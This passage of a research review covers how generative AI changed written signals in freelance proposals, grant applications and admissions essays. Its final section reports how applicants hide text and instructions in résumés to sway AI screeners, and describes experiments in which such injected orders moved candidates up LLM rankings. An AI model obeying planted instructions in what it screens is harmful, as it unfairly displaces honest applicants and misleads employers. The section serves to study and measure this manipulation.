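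Galdin and Silbert measured effort as the time between a worker's first click on the job post and the submission of the application. Before ChatGPT, this time averaged 88 seconds, and half of the workers took less than 42. The measure is rough because it can include time spent on other things. About 30% of applications had no usable time.

### What tailoring was worth

Before ChatGPT, raising an application's tailoring score by one standard deviation, about three points, improved a worker's chance of getting the job as much as bidding $26 less, in a market where the average winning bid was $113. The general qualities had no measurable value to employers. This fits poorly with the experiment by Wiles and colleagues, in which correcting spelling and grammar helped freelancers find work. However, the software in that experiment edited a profile that workers reused for every job.

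Galdin and Silbert argue that employers valued tailoring because it revealed effort. The same worker's proposals scored higher for tailoring when the worker spent longer on them. Among workers who got the job, those whose proposals scored three points higher were about 5 percentage points more likely to finish it with a five-star rating. That link shrank by 41% once the researchers accounted for the time spent on the application, so much of what employers learned from tailoring was that the worker had made an effort.

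Freelancer.com's AI writing tool let workers on qualifying paid plans generate a tailored proposal with one click, based on the job description and their profile. Employers couldn't see who had used it. Proposals written with the tool scored 11.9 on average, more than double the average before ChatGPT.

| | Before ChatGPT | After March 26, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Average tailoring score, all proposals | 5.2 | 7.5 |
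| Average time spent on an application | 88 seconds | 65 seconds |
| Value of one standard deviation more tailoring | $26 | $15 |
| Value of one standard deviation more reputation | $28 | $46 |
| Higher chance of five-star work per three points of tailoring | About 5 percentage points | None detectable |

Scores varied more than before, so an employer could still tell a tailored proposal from a generic one, but the difference no longer indicated how much effort the applicant had made. Among proposals written with the tool, those that took longer to write scored lower.

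Employers on Freelancer.com began to adjust soon after ChatGPT's release. Until then, three more points of tailoring had raised an applicant's chance of getting the job by 30% to 40%. After the site introduced its own AI writing tool, that increase fell to about 10%.

Tailoring was still worth $15 when it no longer predicted good work, which is a little odd. Employers may have been slow to change their habits or valued something that ratings don't record, such as not having to explain the job twice. The later sample contains only 1,659 completed application-to-hire records with usable times, but a link as strong as the earlier one would have shown up.

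### How the model infers ability

These records don't show whether employers hired weaker workers, because nobody observes ability directly and AI may also have changed which jobs employers posted and how well programmers did them. Galdin and Silbert therefore modeled the market as it was before ChatGPT and used the model to simulate the loss of written signals alone.

In the model, each worker has an ability, a, and a lowest acceptable payment for the job, c. The worker chooses a bid, b, and an amount of effort, e, to make the following as large as possible:

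P(b, e) × (b − c) − C(e, a)

P is the chance of getting the job, b − c is the gain from getting it, and C is the cost of the effort, which workers bear whether or not they are hired. As in Spence's theory, this cost is lower for more able workers.

Galdin and Silbert first estimated P by simulating many job posts with competitors drawn from the records, then worked backward from each worker's choices to find c, the lowest payment the worker would accept. Suppose a worker bids $150 and has a 2% chance of getting the job, and each extra dollar on the bid would lower that chance by 0.02 percentage points. If $150 is the best bid, the expected gain of 2 cents from asking for one more dollar must equal the expected loss of 0.02% of b − c. So b − c is $100, and c is $50. These numbers are made up, but the bid and c are close to the actual averages of $149 and $46.

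The model uses the same reasoning to estimate ability. If another minute of writing would raise this worker's chance of being hired by half a percentage point, that minute is worth 50 cents. A worker who stops there must find further effort about as burdensome as losing 50 cents. A worker who keeps writing when others with the same prospects stop must find effort easier, so the model assigns that worker a higher ability.

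Workers' estimated ability had a correlation of 0.55 with how well they tailored their proposals, and employers would pay about $52 more for one standard deviation more ability. Reputation, country and speed of response together explained only about 3% of the differences in ability, so an employer who ignored the proposals could learn little about how able a worker was. More able workers also tended to require somewhat higher payment.

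The term "ability" overstates what the model infers from bids and writing times, since a mediocre programmer with patience and free time would also look able. Effort did predict five-star work, but this only partly supports the interpretation. The estimates also imply that more than a quarter of workers would have paid to get the job. Galdin and Silbert attribute this to workers wanting to build a reputation, a motive their model leaves out.

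### A market without written signals

In the simulation, workers compete only on price. Employers can't learn anything from proposals, so they judge each worker by the average ability of people with a similar reputation, country and response time. Everything else stays as it was before ChatGPT.

Under these conditions, employers hire workers in the top fifth of ability 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. Able workers who require high pay lose the most because they can neither show their ability nor underbid the others, and their chance of getting a job falls 24%. The least able workers who require high pay are 39% more likely to get a job, though from a low starting point.

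The average winning bid falls by 5%, from $108 to $103. Workers' combined benefit falls by 4%, even though they no longer spend anything on writing. Employers hire weaker workers but pay them less, and the employers' benefit rises by less than 1%. The total benefit to workers and employers falls by 1%. The loss of signals therefore changes who gets hired much more than it changes the total benefit.

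These figures describe a hypothetical market in which written signals carry no information. They come from data collected before ChatGPT, so they don't measure what AI did to Freelancer.com. Tuck School of Business calls this hypothetical market a "simulated post-AI job market", which could easily mislead readers. In the real market, tailoring kept more than half of its dollar value.

### Who gained from the tool

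*Signaling in the Age of AI*, by Jingyi Cui, Gabriel Dias and Justin Ye, examines what happened when the AI writing tool arrived on Freelancer.com, using 5.8 million applications for web programming and internet marketing jobs between January and September 2023. Only workers on membership plans costing at least $8.95 a month could use the tool, so Cui and colleagues compared changes in these workers' results with changes in other workers' results over the same months. They measured tailoring by how many words a letter shared with the job post, giving more weight to unusual words.

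The comparison has two weaknesses. OpenAI released GPT-4 only a month before the tool appeared, so the researchers had to assume that its effects had already settled. The two groups also differed from the start. Those with access sent about 19 applications per active week, while the others sent about two.

Access to the tool increased tailoring by 0.16 standard deviations on average, and using it increased tailoring by 1.31. Workers who had previously written generic letters gained the most. Workers who had been one standard deviation above average at tailoring gained only about half the average amount from access.

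It is less clear whether the tool increased callbacks for its users, meaning private messages from an employer. According to the abstract of the paper's first version, from September 2025, access to the tool raised the likelihood of a callback. But the estimated increase of 0.43 percentage points was not significant at the usual 5% level, and the effect faded after two months.

In the newest version, dated November 13, 2026, the estimate is 0.38 percentage points, a 5.2% increase over the earlier rate. It is now statistically significant at the 5% level, but it is not robust to plausible departures from the assumption that both groups would otherwise have followed the same trend. Cui and colleagues call the result suggestive and no longer mention it in the abstract. Later in the paper, they write that users of the tool did not get more callbacks. Fortune's *Is the cover letter dead* (2026),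 published between the two versions, reported without qualification that better-targeted letters led to more interviews.

### A discount on every letter

The evidence about employers is stronger. After the tool arrived, the association between tailoring and callbacks fell by 52%, and the association with job offers disappeared. Both changes began in the first month and lasted for the rest of the study.

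Tailoring also counted for less in letters written without the tool. Before the tool arrived, a letter that was one standard deviation more tailored was associated with about 5 extra callbacks per 1,000 applications, compared with a usual rate of around 70. Afterward, the same difference was associated with about 3 extra callbacks if the worker had not used the tool and 1.5 if they had. Employers may have recognized some of the machine-written letters, which would explain the larger drop for those letters. But they also gave less credit for letters tailored by hand, because they couldn't be sure how a letter had been written.

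That explanation is probably right, but the data don't fully rule out another. A worker who didn't click on the site's tool could still have pasted the job description into ChatGPT, and neither team could observe this. Some of the discount on "unassisted" letters may therefore have applied to letters written by AI.

Cui and colleagues ruled out the explanation that employers judged letters as before but only needed them to be good enough, so that further tailoring stopped mattering once the tool had lifted most letters past that threshold. Before the tool, callbacks rose steadily with tailoring, with no obvious threshold, and afterward the advantage was smaller at every level of tailoring.

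The association between tailoring and callbacks fell by 51% among employers who had hired on the site in the months before the tool arrived, compared with 28% among other employers. The recent employers are unlikely to have learned to discount tailoring from bad hires, since most employers on the site hire for one-off projects and the change came within a month. They probably noticed that the applications looked different from the ones they had received before. Employers without that experience could have heard about ChatGPT in the news, or become suspicious when so many applicants sent tailored letters.

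According to Galdin and Silbert, the time a worker spent on an application still predicted five-star work almost as well after ChatGPT's release as before. But employers can't see how long a worker spent, and they could no longer infer it from how well the application was tailored to the job.

Some of that effort may still reach employers in other ways. Workers sent more than three-quarters of the tool's drafts within a minute of requesting them. When the same worker spent about three minutes longer on a draft, the chance of a job offer was 0.29 percentage points higher, a large difference compared with the average chance of 0.44%. Editing may have improved these letters in ways that word overlap misses. Or workers may have spent longer on the jobs that suited them best, so Cui and colleagues don't treat the result as causal.

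### More weight on reputation, but not on price

As letters lost value, employers relied more on reputation. Cui and colleagues found that the association between reputation and callbacks rose by 22% after the tool arrived, although the association with final offers didn't clearly change. (In the first version of the paper, the callback increase was only 5%.) Galdin and Silbert, who followed the market for longer, found a bigger shift, with the value of a one-standard-deviation increase in reputation rising from $28 before ChatGPT to $46 in 2024.

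A newcomer could once make up for having no reviews by writing a thoughtful proposal. That became harder after ChatGPT, which favors workers who already have a record on the site. Meanwhile, the share of applications from workers who had never won a job on the site rose from 13% before ChatGPT to 21% afterward in Galdin and Silbert's sample.

The simulation also predicts tougher competition on price, but the records show little sign of it. Galdin and Silbert's estimate of how strongly a lower bid helps a worker was almost the same before and after ChatGPT. In Cui's data, average bids and winning bids both stayed level for the five months after the tool appeared. Both teams did, however, observe the shift toward reputation.

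The share of jobs that led to a hire and the share that workers completed also stayed about the same. Cui and colleagues suggest that employers made up for the weaker letters by relying on work histories. That may be true, but a stable hiring rate doesn't show whether employers hired the right people. The stable completion rate is slightly better evidence, since a collapse in worker quality would probably have lowered it. But a weak programmer might now use ChatGPT to finish a job they couldn't have finished in 2021. The claim that the market became less meritocratic therefore still depends mainly on Galdin and Silbert's simulation.

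### From coding jobs to salaried posts

Knowledge at Wharton's *AI is killing the cover letter* uses the Freelancer.com findings as evidence about job applications in general, although neither study covers an ordinary salaried job. In Fortune, Judd Kessler says employers "stopped relying on cover letters in their hiring decisions" as the tool spread. That is a fair description of final offers on this site but too strong for callbacks, where about half of the association remained.

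There are good reasons to expect something similar elsewhere. A hospital hiring a data analyst also reads applications from strangers, guesses at their interest and ability, and interviews a few. It can't tell who used an AI assistant either. If employers with $100 jobs realized within a month that tailored letters had become easy to produce, a professional recruiter who reads letters every day should be able to do the same.

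The size of the effect may be different, though. A letter that took an evening to write could have revealed more about the applicant's interest than the modest signal of an 88-second proposal, so there was more information to lose. On the other hand, salaried employers also have résumés, references and long interviews, and the letter may never have mattered much to them. In the Dutch experiment by Abbas Nejad and colleagues, ChatGPT improved students' cover letters without clearly making recruiters more interested in interviewing them.

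Employers on Freelancer.com see reviews from previous customers beside each application, but a graduate looking for a first job or a seventeen-year-old applying to college has no comparable record. Cui and colleagues warn that losing the written application as a signal could do more damage in such cases.

The site also limits how many applications each worker can send. During the study, free members could send six a month, and members who paid $8.95 could send 100. Cui and colleagues think these limits may explain why the tool didn't produce a flood of applications. Most employers don't have such limits. Applications per job doubled in Galdin and Silbert's longer sample, but that result compares whole periods before and after ChatGPT, so other changes in the market may have contributed.

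A bad hire also costs an employer less on Freelancer.com. Galdin suggests that an employer could hire someone for the first tenth of a job to test their work. Such a trial is much harder to arrange with an analyst who has to resign from another job first.

Pay may be the most important difference. In the simulation, employers neither gain nor lose overall because the weaker workers they hire also charge less. A hospital with a fixed pay scale would pay the weaker analyst the full salary.

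## Grant proposals and admissions essays: text analyses and submission counts

Research funders and universities, like employers with fixed pay scales, can't pay less for a weaker applicant. They also rely on longer writing than most employers do, and they can't test applicants with a short trial job. The evidence on AI in these applications comes mainly from funders' submission counts and statistical analyses of the texts.

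### Record numbers of proposals in Europe

The European Union's Marie Skłodowska-Curie Actions (MSCA) pay for doctoral training and postdoctoral research. Their postdoctoral fellowships drew 10,360 proposals in 2024 and 17,066 in 2025, according to *MSCA Postdoctoral Fellowships 2025 receives record number of 17,066 proposals* (2025). *MSCA Postdoctoral Fellowships 2026 receives record number of 21,627 applications* (2026) reports that the 2026 total of 21,627 was the highest for any funding scheme in 40 years of EU research programs.

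Other European schemes also received more applications. MSCA-GLOPOL's *European Commission Announces Submission Figures for MSCA Doctoral Networks 2026 Call* (2026) gives the figures for doctoral training. The Brussels Times' *EU research grant applications surge 60% amid €594m funding limit* (2026) covers the European Research Council (ERC), which funds projects that researchers propose themselves.

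| Scheme | Earlier call | Later call | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSCA postdoctoral fellowships, 2024 to 2025 | 10,360 | 17,066 | 65% |
| MSCA postdoctoral fellowships, 2025 to 2026 | 17,066 | 21,627 | 27% |
| MSCA doctoral networks, 2025 to 2026 | 1,616 | 1,939 | 20% |
| ERC grants for early-career researchers, latest call | About 4,800 | 7,710 | 60% |
| ERC grants for established researchers, 2024 to 2026 | 2,534 | 3,458 | 37% |

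Budgets have not kept up with submissions. The 2025 fellowship call funded 1,610 of 16,836 eligible proposals, or 9.6%, according to *MSCA awards €404.3 million to postdoctoral researchers* (2026). The original 2026 budget would fund about 1,600 projects, or 7.4% of the proposals. In October 2026 the European Commission added more than €210 million across two programs and two years, which Marie Skłodowska-Curie Actions (2026) expects to support over 700 more researchers.

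AI may have contributed to the rise, but there are other good explanations. Science|Business' *Success rates for Marie Skłodowska-Curie Actions are set to dip below 10%* says the likely cause in 2025 was the EU's campaign to recruit researchers from abroad while the United States was cutting science funding and cracking down on immigration, though nobody can be sure. ChatGPT was also well over a year old when researchers wrote their 2024 proposals, so its release alone can't explain a 65% jump the following year. But researchers may have adopted it gradually, and later models write better proposals.

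Comparing the schemes doesn't show whether AI use or emigration from the United States explains the rise in applications. Applications from early-career researchers grew faster than those from established ones, but younger researchers may be more willing both to move abroad and to use AI. Doctoral networks, which require several institutions to agree on a joint training program, grew least. That fits both explanations, since an AI assistant can't negotiate the agreement and institutions can't emigrate. Repeat applications may also have contributed, since some of the 15,000 people rejected in the 2025 fellowship call presumably tried again in 2026.

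### The American limit on applications

A clearer sign of AI's effect would be a jump in the number of proposals each researcher submits. In notice NOT-OD-25-132, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH, 2025) cited evidence that AI tools had enabled individual investigators to submit more than 40 different applications in a single round. It argued that such volumes could unfairly strain its review process.

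Since the round of September 25, 2025, NIH has accepted no more than six applications per principal investigator in a calendar year. The limit covers new applications, renewals, resubmissions and revisions, including those for jointly led projects. Training grants and conference grants are exempt. NIH acknowledged that relatively few investigators averaged more than six a year. The limit therefore targets the few who submit the most and would do little about a general rise in which thousands of people each submit one more proposal. The NIH notice does not give total submissions, so it is not evidence that the United States has had a rise like Europe's.

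Under the same notice, NIH will not treat applications "substantially developed by AI" as the applicant's original ideas, although it allows AI help with limited parts of an application. If it detects AI after making an award, it may refer the case for a misconduct investigation, withhold future awards or end the grant.

NIH can enforce the limit by counting applications, but the originality rule is much harder to enforce because NIH has to decide what AI contributed to each one.

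### Detecting AI in many texts and in one

Researchers can estimate how much AI text a large collection contains without knowing which documents contain it. They start with a sample of text that people wrote before ChatGPT and a sample that a model wrote or rewrote. Some words are more common in the AI sample, so the researchers can work out what mixture of the two samples would produce the word frequencies in a new collection.

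Suppose a word occurs in 2% of human sentences and 10% of AI sentences, and a funder finds it in 360 of 10,000 new sentences, or 3.6%. If AI wrote a share α of the sentences, the expected frequency is

0.02(1 − α) + 0.10α

This equals 0.036 when α is 20%. Chance would seldom move the estimate by more than five percentage points, and using hundreds of words instead of one makes it more precise.

But the word is poor evidence about any single sentence. In this example, the word appears in 200 of the 2,000 sentences AI wrote and 160 of the 8,000 people wrote. A funder who treated it as proof of AI would be wrong about 44% of the sentences that contain it. Checking many words across a whole document is more reliable, but a proposal's abstract might have only a dozen sentences to check, compared with thousands in the collection.

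Known errors also do less harm in estimates for a large collection than in decisions about individuals. If a detector wrongly flags one human essay in 200, a researcher can measure that rate on old essays and correct the total for it. But a university that rejected everyone the detector flagged would turn away about 100 of every 20,000 honest writers without knowing which ones they were.

Some errors remain even with a larger collection. For example, if people who read a lot of AI text start using words that are common in it, the estimate will rise even when they write every sentence themselves.

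Commercial detectors can now do fairly well on single essays. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, applied one, GPTZero, to 7,462 applications to an American master's program in public policy. It flagged virtually no essays from the three admissions cycles before ChatGPT, when any flag would have been false. Isley and colleagues also found no sign that it wrongly flagged international applicants more often, a problem earlier research had found in such tools.

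GPTZero's "AI written" label includes human drafts that AI has rewritten, so even a correct flag doesn't show who had the ideas. NIH's rule is about who had the ideas.

### AI use and success in grant proposals

Qian, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Large Language Models and the Direction and Impact*, used the mixture method on the abstracts of American grant proposals. Two large research universities gave them confidential records of about 4,100 proposals to NIH and 1,600 to the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds most other fields of science. These records included rejected proposals, which researchers can rarely see. They also analyzed about 74,000 published NIH awards and 57,000 from NSF. All the projects had start dates from 2021 to 2025.

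Estimated AI use was fairly stable until late 2022 and rose sharply from 2023. Abstracts from 2023 onward fell into two clusters, one with almost no AI text and another in which AI had modified roughly 10% to 15% of the sentences, or one or two in an abstract of a dozen. The estimates for single abstracts are too rough to justify accusing anyone, but errors tend to average out when researchers compare thousands of abstracts.

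To measure how unusual each project was, Qian and colleagues used a model that represents abstracts as points, with similar research close together. They ranked abstracts by their average distance from everything the same agency had funded the year before, then compared proposals by the same investigator. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of AI use was associated with a drop of about five percentile points in this ranking for NSF awards and four for NIH awards. The pattern was the same in the confidential sample, which included unfunded and pending proposals.

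The proposals with more AI text probably contained more conventional ideas, not just more conventional wording. When Qian and colleagues had a model rewrite abstracts from 2021, the new wording hardly changed the distances. AI didn't necessarily make the ideas conventional, though. Investigators may write up their boldest projects themselves and let an assistant write up the routine ones.

At NIH, the same shift from low to high AI use was associated with a chance of funding about 4 percentage points higher. At NSF there was no clear relationship, but the NSF sample was less than half the size of NIH's, so a modest relationship would have been harder to detect. Qian and colleagues speculate that NIH reviewers may favor safe projects that reliably produce papers.

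NIH awards with more AI text also produced about 5% more publications, though not clearly more highly cited ones. This gives no sign that AI helped poor projects get past reviewers, but the finding covers only the first year or two after an award, and both breakthroughs and failures often take longer to appear.

### Whose style the models use

Admissions essays cannot be checked later against a list of publications, so researchers have instead compared AI-generated essays with those of real applicants, whose backgrounds are on record.

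Alvero, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models, social demography, and hegemony*, gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the essay questions used by the University of California and by an engineering program at a selective private university. They compared more than 25,000 AI essays with over 150,000 human ones, using software that counts how often a text uses verbs, analytical language and other categories of words. The AI essays varied less than the human ones, and their style was closest to that of applicants with more social advantages, such as college-educated parents or a home in a prosperous area.

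The abstract adds that the models wrote most like men. This held for the features on which men and women differed most, but the pattern often reversed when the researchers considered several features together or looked only at applicants from public schools. The finding about social class is firmer. In *Algorithmic Tradeoffs, Applied NLP, and the State-of-the-Art Fallacy* (2025), researchers trained software to predict applicants' backgrounds from their essays, then ran it on essays by GPT, Claude and Mistral models. The software tended to label the AI essays as the work of privately schooled applicants with college-educated parents.

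*Poor Alignment and Steerability of Large Language Models* (2025), by several of the same researchers, tested whether telling a model about the applicant fixes this, using eight models and essays from 30,000 real applicants. Adding an applicant's demographic details to the request barely brought the model's style closer to that of people with the same background. An applicant who says her parents are farmworkers may therefore get an essay that mentions the farm but is written in much the same style as everyone else's.

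These experiments exaggerate the problem in one respect, because the models were given little material. Real applicants can supply their own stories and writing samples, then edit the result.

### Have real essays become more alike?

The essays applicants submit have changed too. In *The Creative Link Between Words and Ideas is Weakening*, Moon, Kushlev and colleagues compared personal statements that 372,793 applicants wrote before or after ChatGPT's release. The later essays used more varied words but expressed more similar ideas, both within an essay and from one essay to another. Controlled experiments produced the same pattern when people used AI, which makes it more likely that AI caused at least part of the change.

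Readers rated the later essays as more creative because their wording was more varied, even though their ideas had become more alike. An admissions officer's sense that an essay is original may therefore be a less reliable sign that its ideas are original than it used to be.

Lee, Borchers and colleagues (2026), in *The Digital Divide in Generative AI*, studied 81,663 applications to a selective American engineering school from 2020 to 2024. They identified poorer students by their fee waivers, which go to applicants in financial need. The averages for features such as word length and sentence complexity grew more similar between poorer and richer applicants' essays. This is weaker evidence than Moon's that essays are becoming more alike, because two groups' averages can converge while the essays within each group remain as varied as ever. The convergence began before ChatGPT but sped up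 after 2023.

Lee and colleagues estimated that in 2024 AI accounted for about 10% of the text in poorer applicants' essays and 8% in richer applicants'. Their method found 3% to 5% even before AI tools were in wide use, so much of each figure may be background error, and the rise is more credible than the exact levels. Lee and colleagues stress that their estimates describe overall trends and don't identify individual AI users.

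It is harder to tell whether essays still predict anything. Word patterns in earlier essays correlated with applicants' test scores and later college grades, but also with their families' income. If AI makes applicants' writing styles more alike, admissions officers will lose some evidence of both academic ability and wealth, though they may be better off without the evidence of wealth.

In *Good human thinking populates AI's semantic blind spots*, Moon, Johnson and colleagues (2026) looked at ideas instead of style. The blind spots are ideas that AI rarely produces. They measured how far the ideas in thousands of human essays, written between 2018 and 2022, were from those in essays by GPT-5-mini. Applicants whose ideas were further from the model's had slightly higher SAT scores and college grades. Each additional standard deviation of distance was associated with grades 0.05 standard deviations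 higher, enough to move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd.

So unusual ideas in a human essay contained a little information about the writer's later grades, and an assistant that steers applicants toward common ideas could remove that information. This could happen even if applicants use different assistants. When Moon and colleagues asked 66 models for new uses for a brick, the models' suggestions covered a narrower range than people's.

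All of this evidence on prediction comes from essays that people wrote without ChatGPT. A test of newer essays would have to compare them with the grades of students who entered college in 2024 or later, and it would exclude everyone the colleges rejected.

### Officers who suspect AI

The master's program that Isley and colleagues studied prohibited AI and required applicants to sign a statement that they had not used it. In the 2025 cycle, 56% of applicants submitted at least one essay that GPTZero classified as AI-written with high confidence. The share was 69% among international applicants and 39% among Americans.

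The essays got better after ChatGPT's release, especially those by international applicants. Isley and colleagues had a language model score them on seven qualities and weighted the scores to match admissions officers' judgments. Grammar, style and clarity improved a lot, while qualities such as leadership and commitment to public service improved only modestly.

Yet the program admitted applicants less often if GPTZero had flagged their essays. In the 2023 and 2024 cycles, each flagged essay was associated with a 7.7 percentage point lower chance of admission. After the researchers controlled for about 400 facts about each applicant and their previous universities, the difference was 1.5 points per essay, or about 3.5 points for a typical AI user, who submitted more than two flagged essays. Other differences between applicants therefore explain most of the original gap, and may explain some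 of the rest.

The program didn't run essays through a detector, so any penalty must have come from readers' own impressions. To test those impressions, Isley and colleagues asked five admissions officers to rate up to 100 essays each, half of them probably written by AI. An officer would rank an AI essay as more suspicious than a human one about 70% of the time. The recruiters in Abbas Nejad and colleagues' experiment did no better than chance, perhaps because letters that students worked on with ChatGPT are harder to spot than essays written mostly by AI.

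Still, GPTZero classed as human almost a third of the essays that officers thought were probably AI-written. The officers gave lower ratings to essays they suspected, even after the researchers accounted for measured quality. Once both suspicion and quality were accounted for, whether AI had written an essay made no detectable difference to its rating. Officers may therefore be marking down honest applicants whose prose sounds like AI, but not AI users whose essays escape suspicion. Alternatively, the officers may have disliked something in the suspected essays that the quality scores missed.

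AI use may hurt poorer applicants more. At the engineering school, applicants whose essays had an estimated 20% AI text had lower odds of a favorable decision than similar applicants whose essays showed none. The odds were 17% lower for richer applicants and 33% lower for poorer ones. Lee and colleagues suggest that poorer students may use AI in more recognizable ways, or that readers may be more suspicious when their essays are polished, but they couldn't test either explanation. The master's program that Isley and colleagues studied overhauled its admissions process after seeing its own results.

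### A plan and a person

AI text was associated with better results at NIH and worse results at the two universities. The studies aren't directly comparable, because Qian and colleagues compared proposals by the same investigator, while the admissions studies compared different people. Reviewers and admissions officers also want different things from a text.

A grant proposal is supposed to convey a plan. If a biologist proposes to test a drug on 40 mice, a reviewer can judge whether 40 is enough without knowing who wrote the sentence. Suppose an AI assistant corrected the number from 15 to 40 and added a control group. If the laboratory follows the revised plan, the help improves the research. But the reviewer loses a warning that the biologist didn't know how to design the experiment. Earlier publications and preliminary results can partly replace that warning, although a newcomer has few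 of either.

An admissions essay is supposed to show what an applicant is like. Suppose a seventeen-year-old writes about the summer her grandfather closed his shop. If an AI assistant only fixes her spelling, the admissions officer loses very little. If it also suggests that she learned resilience from the experience, the officer can no longer tell what she made of it herself. The officer still learns that she worked in the shop, which a teacher might confirm, but the essay had room for only a few such facts, and the officer wanted to know how she thought about them.

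Similar texts also create different problems for admissions offices and funders. Applicants may remain as varied as before even if their essays become alike, and an interview could still reveal their differences. But when proposals become alike, laboratories may carry out more similar research, and a funder can't choose an unusual project that nobody proposed.

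## Hidden text and instructions aimed at AI screeners

Hidden text prevents a manager from reading everything in a résumé, whereas an admissions officer can read every word of an essay they suspect AI wrote. Researchers have counted how often applicants hide text and have tested separately whether the tactic works.

### A count in real résumés

Zhang and colleagues searched 196,682 résumés held by hireEZ, a recruiting-software company. About 83,000 came from a product that matches applicants to jobs and dated from July 2024 to November 2025. The rest came from employers' applicant-tracking systems and went back to July 2019.

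The main detector worked in two steps. Simple rules first picked out text that a person would struggle to see, such as text that was tiny or almost the color of the page. About 2% of résumés contained such text. A language model then classified each passage as either an attempt to influence screening or an accident, such as a watermark left over from file conversion. It found attempts in 2,030 résumés, about 1% of the total.

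Zhang and colleagues call this a lower bound, but the true figure could be somewhat lower or much higher. Their manual checks suggest that about 14% of the detector's flags were false alarms. They also inspected 100 résumés that two detectors had passed and found nothing hidden. That result is still compatible with hidden content in up to about 3% of all passed résumés, and at that rate the detectors would have missed more cases than they caught.

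Over 90% of the flagged résumés contained no instruction. Most hid a list of skills, and others hid work experience, a certificate or requirements copied from the job advertisement. By these figures, about 140 résumés, or one in 1,400, contained a hidden instruction. General-purpose detectors of prompt injection did badly because they look for commands. Two of the three that Zhang and colleagues tried found no more than 7% of the known cases, and the third flagged nearly everything.

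The researchers never checked whether the hidden keywords were true, so it is unknown how many were false. Mintz's *AI Prompt Injections*, a law firm's advice to employers, nonetheless describes them as fabricated skills and fictitious work history. Kingery's *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools* (2026), a Duke University news release about the study, adds that some applicants may have used templates without knowing that they contained hidden text.

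### A sevenfold rise and a falling share

Kingery also reports that "the numbers rose sevenfold" between July 2024 and November 2025. Zhang and colleagues give no such figure, and the shares they report fell over that period. In the tracking systems, hidden text appeared in 0.6% to 0.8% of résumés from 2019 to 2023, about 1.2% in 2024 and 0.67% in the second half of 2025. In the matching product, the share fell from around 1.5% to around 1%.

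The release probably refers to the number of résumés with hidden text, not their share. Its dates are the same as those of the matching product, the only source for which the researchers knew the total volume and could estimate monthly counts. If the count rose sevenfold while the share fell by a third, the total number of résumés must have grown about tenfold. Some of that growth may reflect new customers for hireEZ. The higher count means more work for whoever checks the files, but it doesn't show that applicants became more inclined to hide text.

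Zhang and colleagues suspect that publicity about prompt injection caused the jump in 2024 and that fear of getting caught caused the later decline, but they didn't test either explanation. The cases from 2019 were mostly hidden keywords meant for older search software.

### Why other counts are higher

Other sources give figures from 1% to 41%. The résumé counts by Greenhouse and the staffing firm ManpowerGroup come from *Recruiters use AI to scan resumes. Applicants are trying to trick it*, an October 2025 New York Times report published in The Star. The survey figures come from Greenhouse's *An AI Trust Crisis* (2025).

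| Source | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| hireEZ, 2019 to 2025 | Résumés with text hidden to influence screening | About 1% |
| Greenhouse, first half of 2025 | Résumés containing a trick | 1% |
| ManpowerGroup, per year | AI-scanned résumés with hidden text | About 10% |
| Greenhouse survey | US job seekers who said they had used hidden text | 41% |
| Greenhouse survey | US hiring managers who said they had caught it | 22% |

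Greenhouse's two figures for applicants, 41% and 1%, can both be right. The first is the share of job seekers surveyed who said they had ever used the trick, and the second is the share of résumés that contained hidden text. If 41% of job seekers hid text in one of every 41 applications, employers would find it in 1% of résumés. Likewise, a hiring manager who caught one case among hundreds of résumés would count toward the 22%. Some job seekers may also have said yes because they had added ordinary, visible keywords to get past a filter.

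ManpowerGroup's 10% is harder to explain, since it too is a share of résumés. A looser definition might explain part of the difference. At hireEZ, about half the résumés with hard-to-see text turned out to have it for innocent reasons, so a firm that counted all such text would report roughly twice as many cases. The remaining fivefold gap may come from differences in the jobs, the applicants or the files that ManpowerGroup chooses to scan with AI.

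### Whether it works

Zhang and colleagues could not tell whether the hidden text helped anyone, because their data didn't include hiring decisions. They chose not to experiment on live systems because doing so might have harmed real applicants.

Some applicants report getting more interviews after adding hidden instructions to their résumés. One graduate told the New York Times that she got one interview from about 60 applications with her normal résumé, then six interviews and a job from about 30 more with hidden instructions added. Luck alone would rarely produce a difference that large for a given person, but she may have changed other things between the two rounds, and people for whom the trick failed have less reason to contact a reporter. Ohio Employer Law Blog's *If you don’t know about prompt injection yet, you need to* (2026) describes a man who reported an interview within a day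 of adding such text, after months without success, but does not claim to know whether the text was the reason.

*Your AI Resume Hacks Probably Won't Fool Hiring Algorithms* (Rumage, 2025) reports that recruiters, by contrast, say hidden prompts don't work and can lose applicants an interview. But recruiters mostly know about the attempts that someone caught. ManpowerGroup told the New York Times that some still get through and that it discovers them only afterward.

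Controlled experiments avoid both biases. In *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models* (2026), Baxi, Xu and colleagues had two models rank pools of ten invented applicants for an IT support job. They edited one résumé to include a sentence that either praised the candidate or instructed the model to favor them. In some pools all ten candidates had five years of experience, and in others five of the ten had ten years. The table shows how many places the candidate rose on average.

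| Who added the sentence | DeepSeek-V3.2, praise | DeepSeek-V3.2, order | GPT-4o-mini, praise | GPT-4o-mini, order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of ten equal candidates | 4.2 | 4.1 | 0.6 | 2.4 |
| A stronger candidate in a mixed pool | 1.5 | 2.0 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| A weaker candidate in a mixed pool | 3.0 | 6.5 | 0.0 | 2.6 |

In a pool of ten equal candidates, the average starting position is 5.5, so a candidate who always finished first would gain 4.5 places. With DeepSeek-V3.2, the gain was close to that whether the sentence was praise or an order. With GPT-4o-mini, praise mostly had no effect, but an order often worked.

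Baxi and colleagues conclude that differences in quality limit the effect and that weaker candidates "occasionally" outrank stronger ones. This understates the effect of a direct order on DeepSeek-V3.2. Even if the model ranks all five stronger candidates above the five weaker ones, the weaker ones start no lower than eighth on average, so a gain of 6.5 places puts them between first and second, ahead of nearly every stronger candidate.

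The advantage shrank as more candidates used the trick, and it was close to zero once about 80% of a pool did. Baxi and colleagues read this as the ranking becoming more resilient, but much of the decline is arithmetic. If eight of ten equal candidates add the sentence and the model follows it every time, they share the top eight places and gain only one place each on average. The other two drop to the bottom and lose four places each on average. The model is as easy to manipulate as before, and the harm now falls on the candidates who didn't add the sentence.

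These effect sizes apply to a test of one job and two models that are no longer the newest. The prompt contained only a simple request and the résumés, with no warning about planted instructions, and no human read the shortlist.

### Which text works, and on which systems

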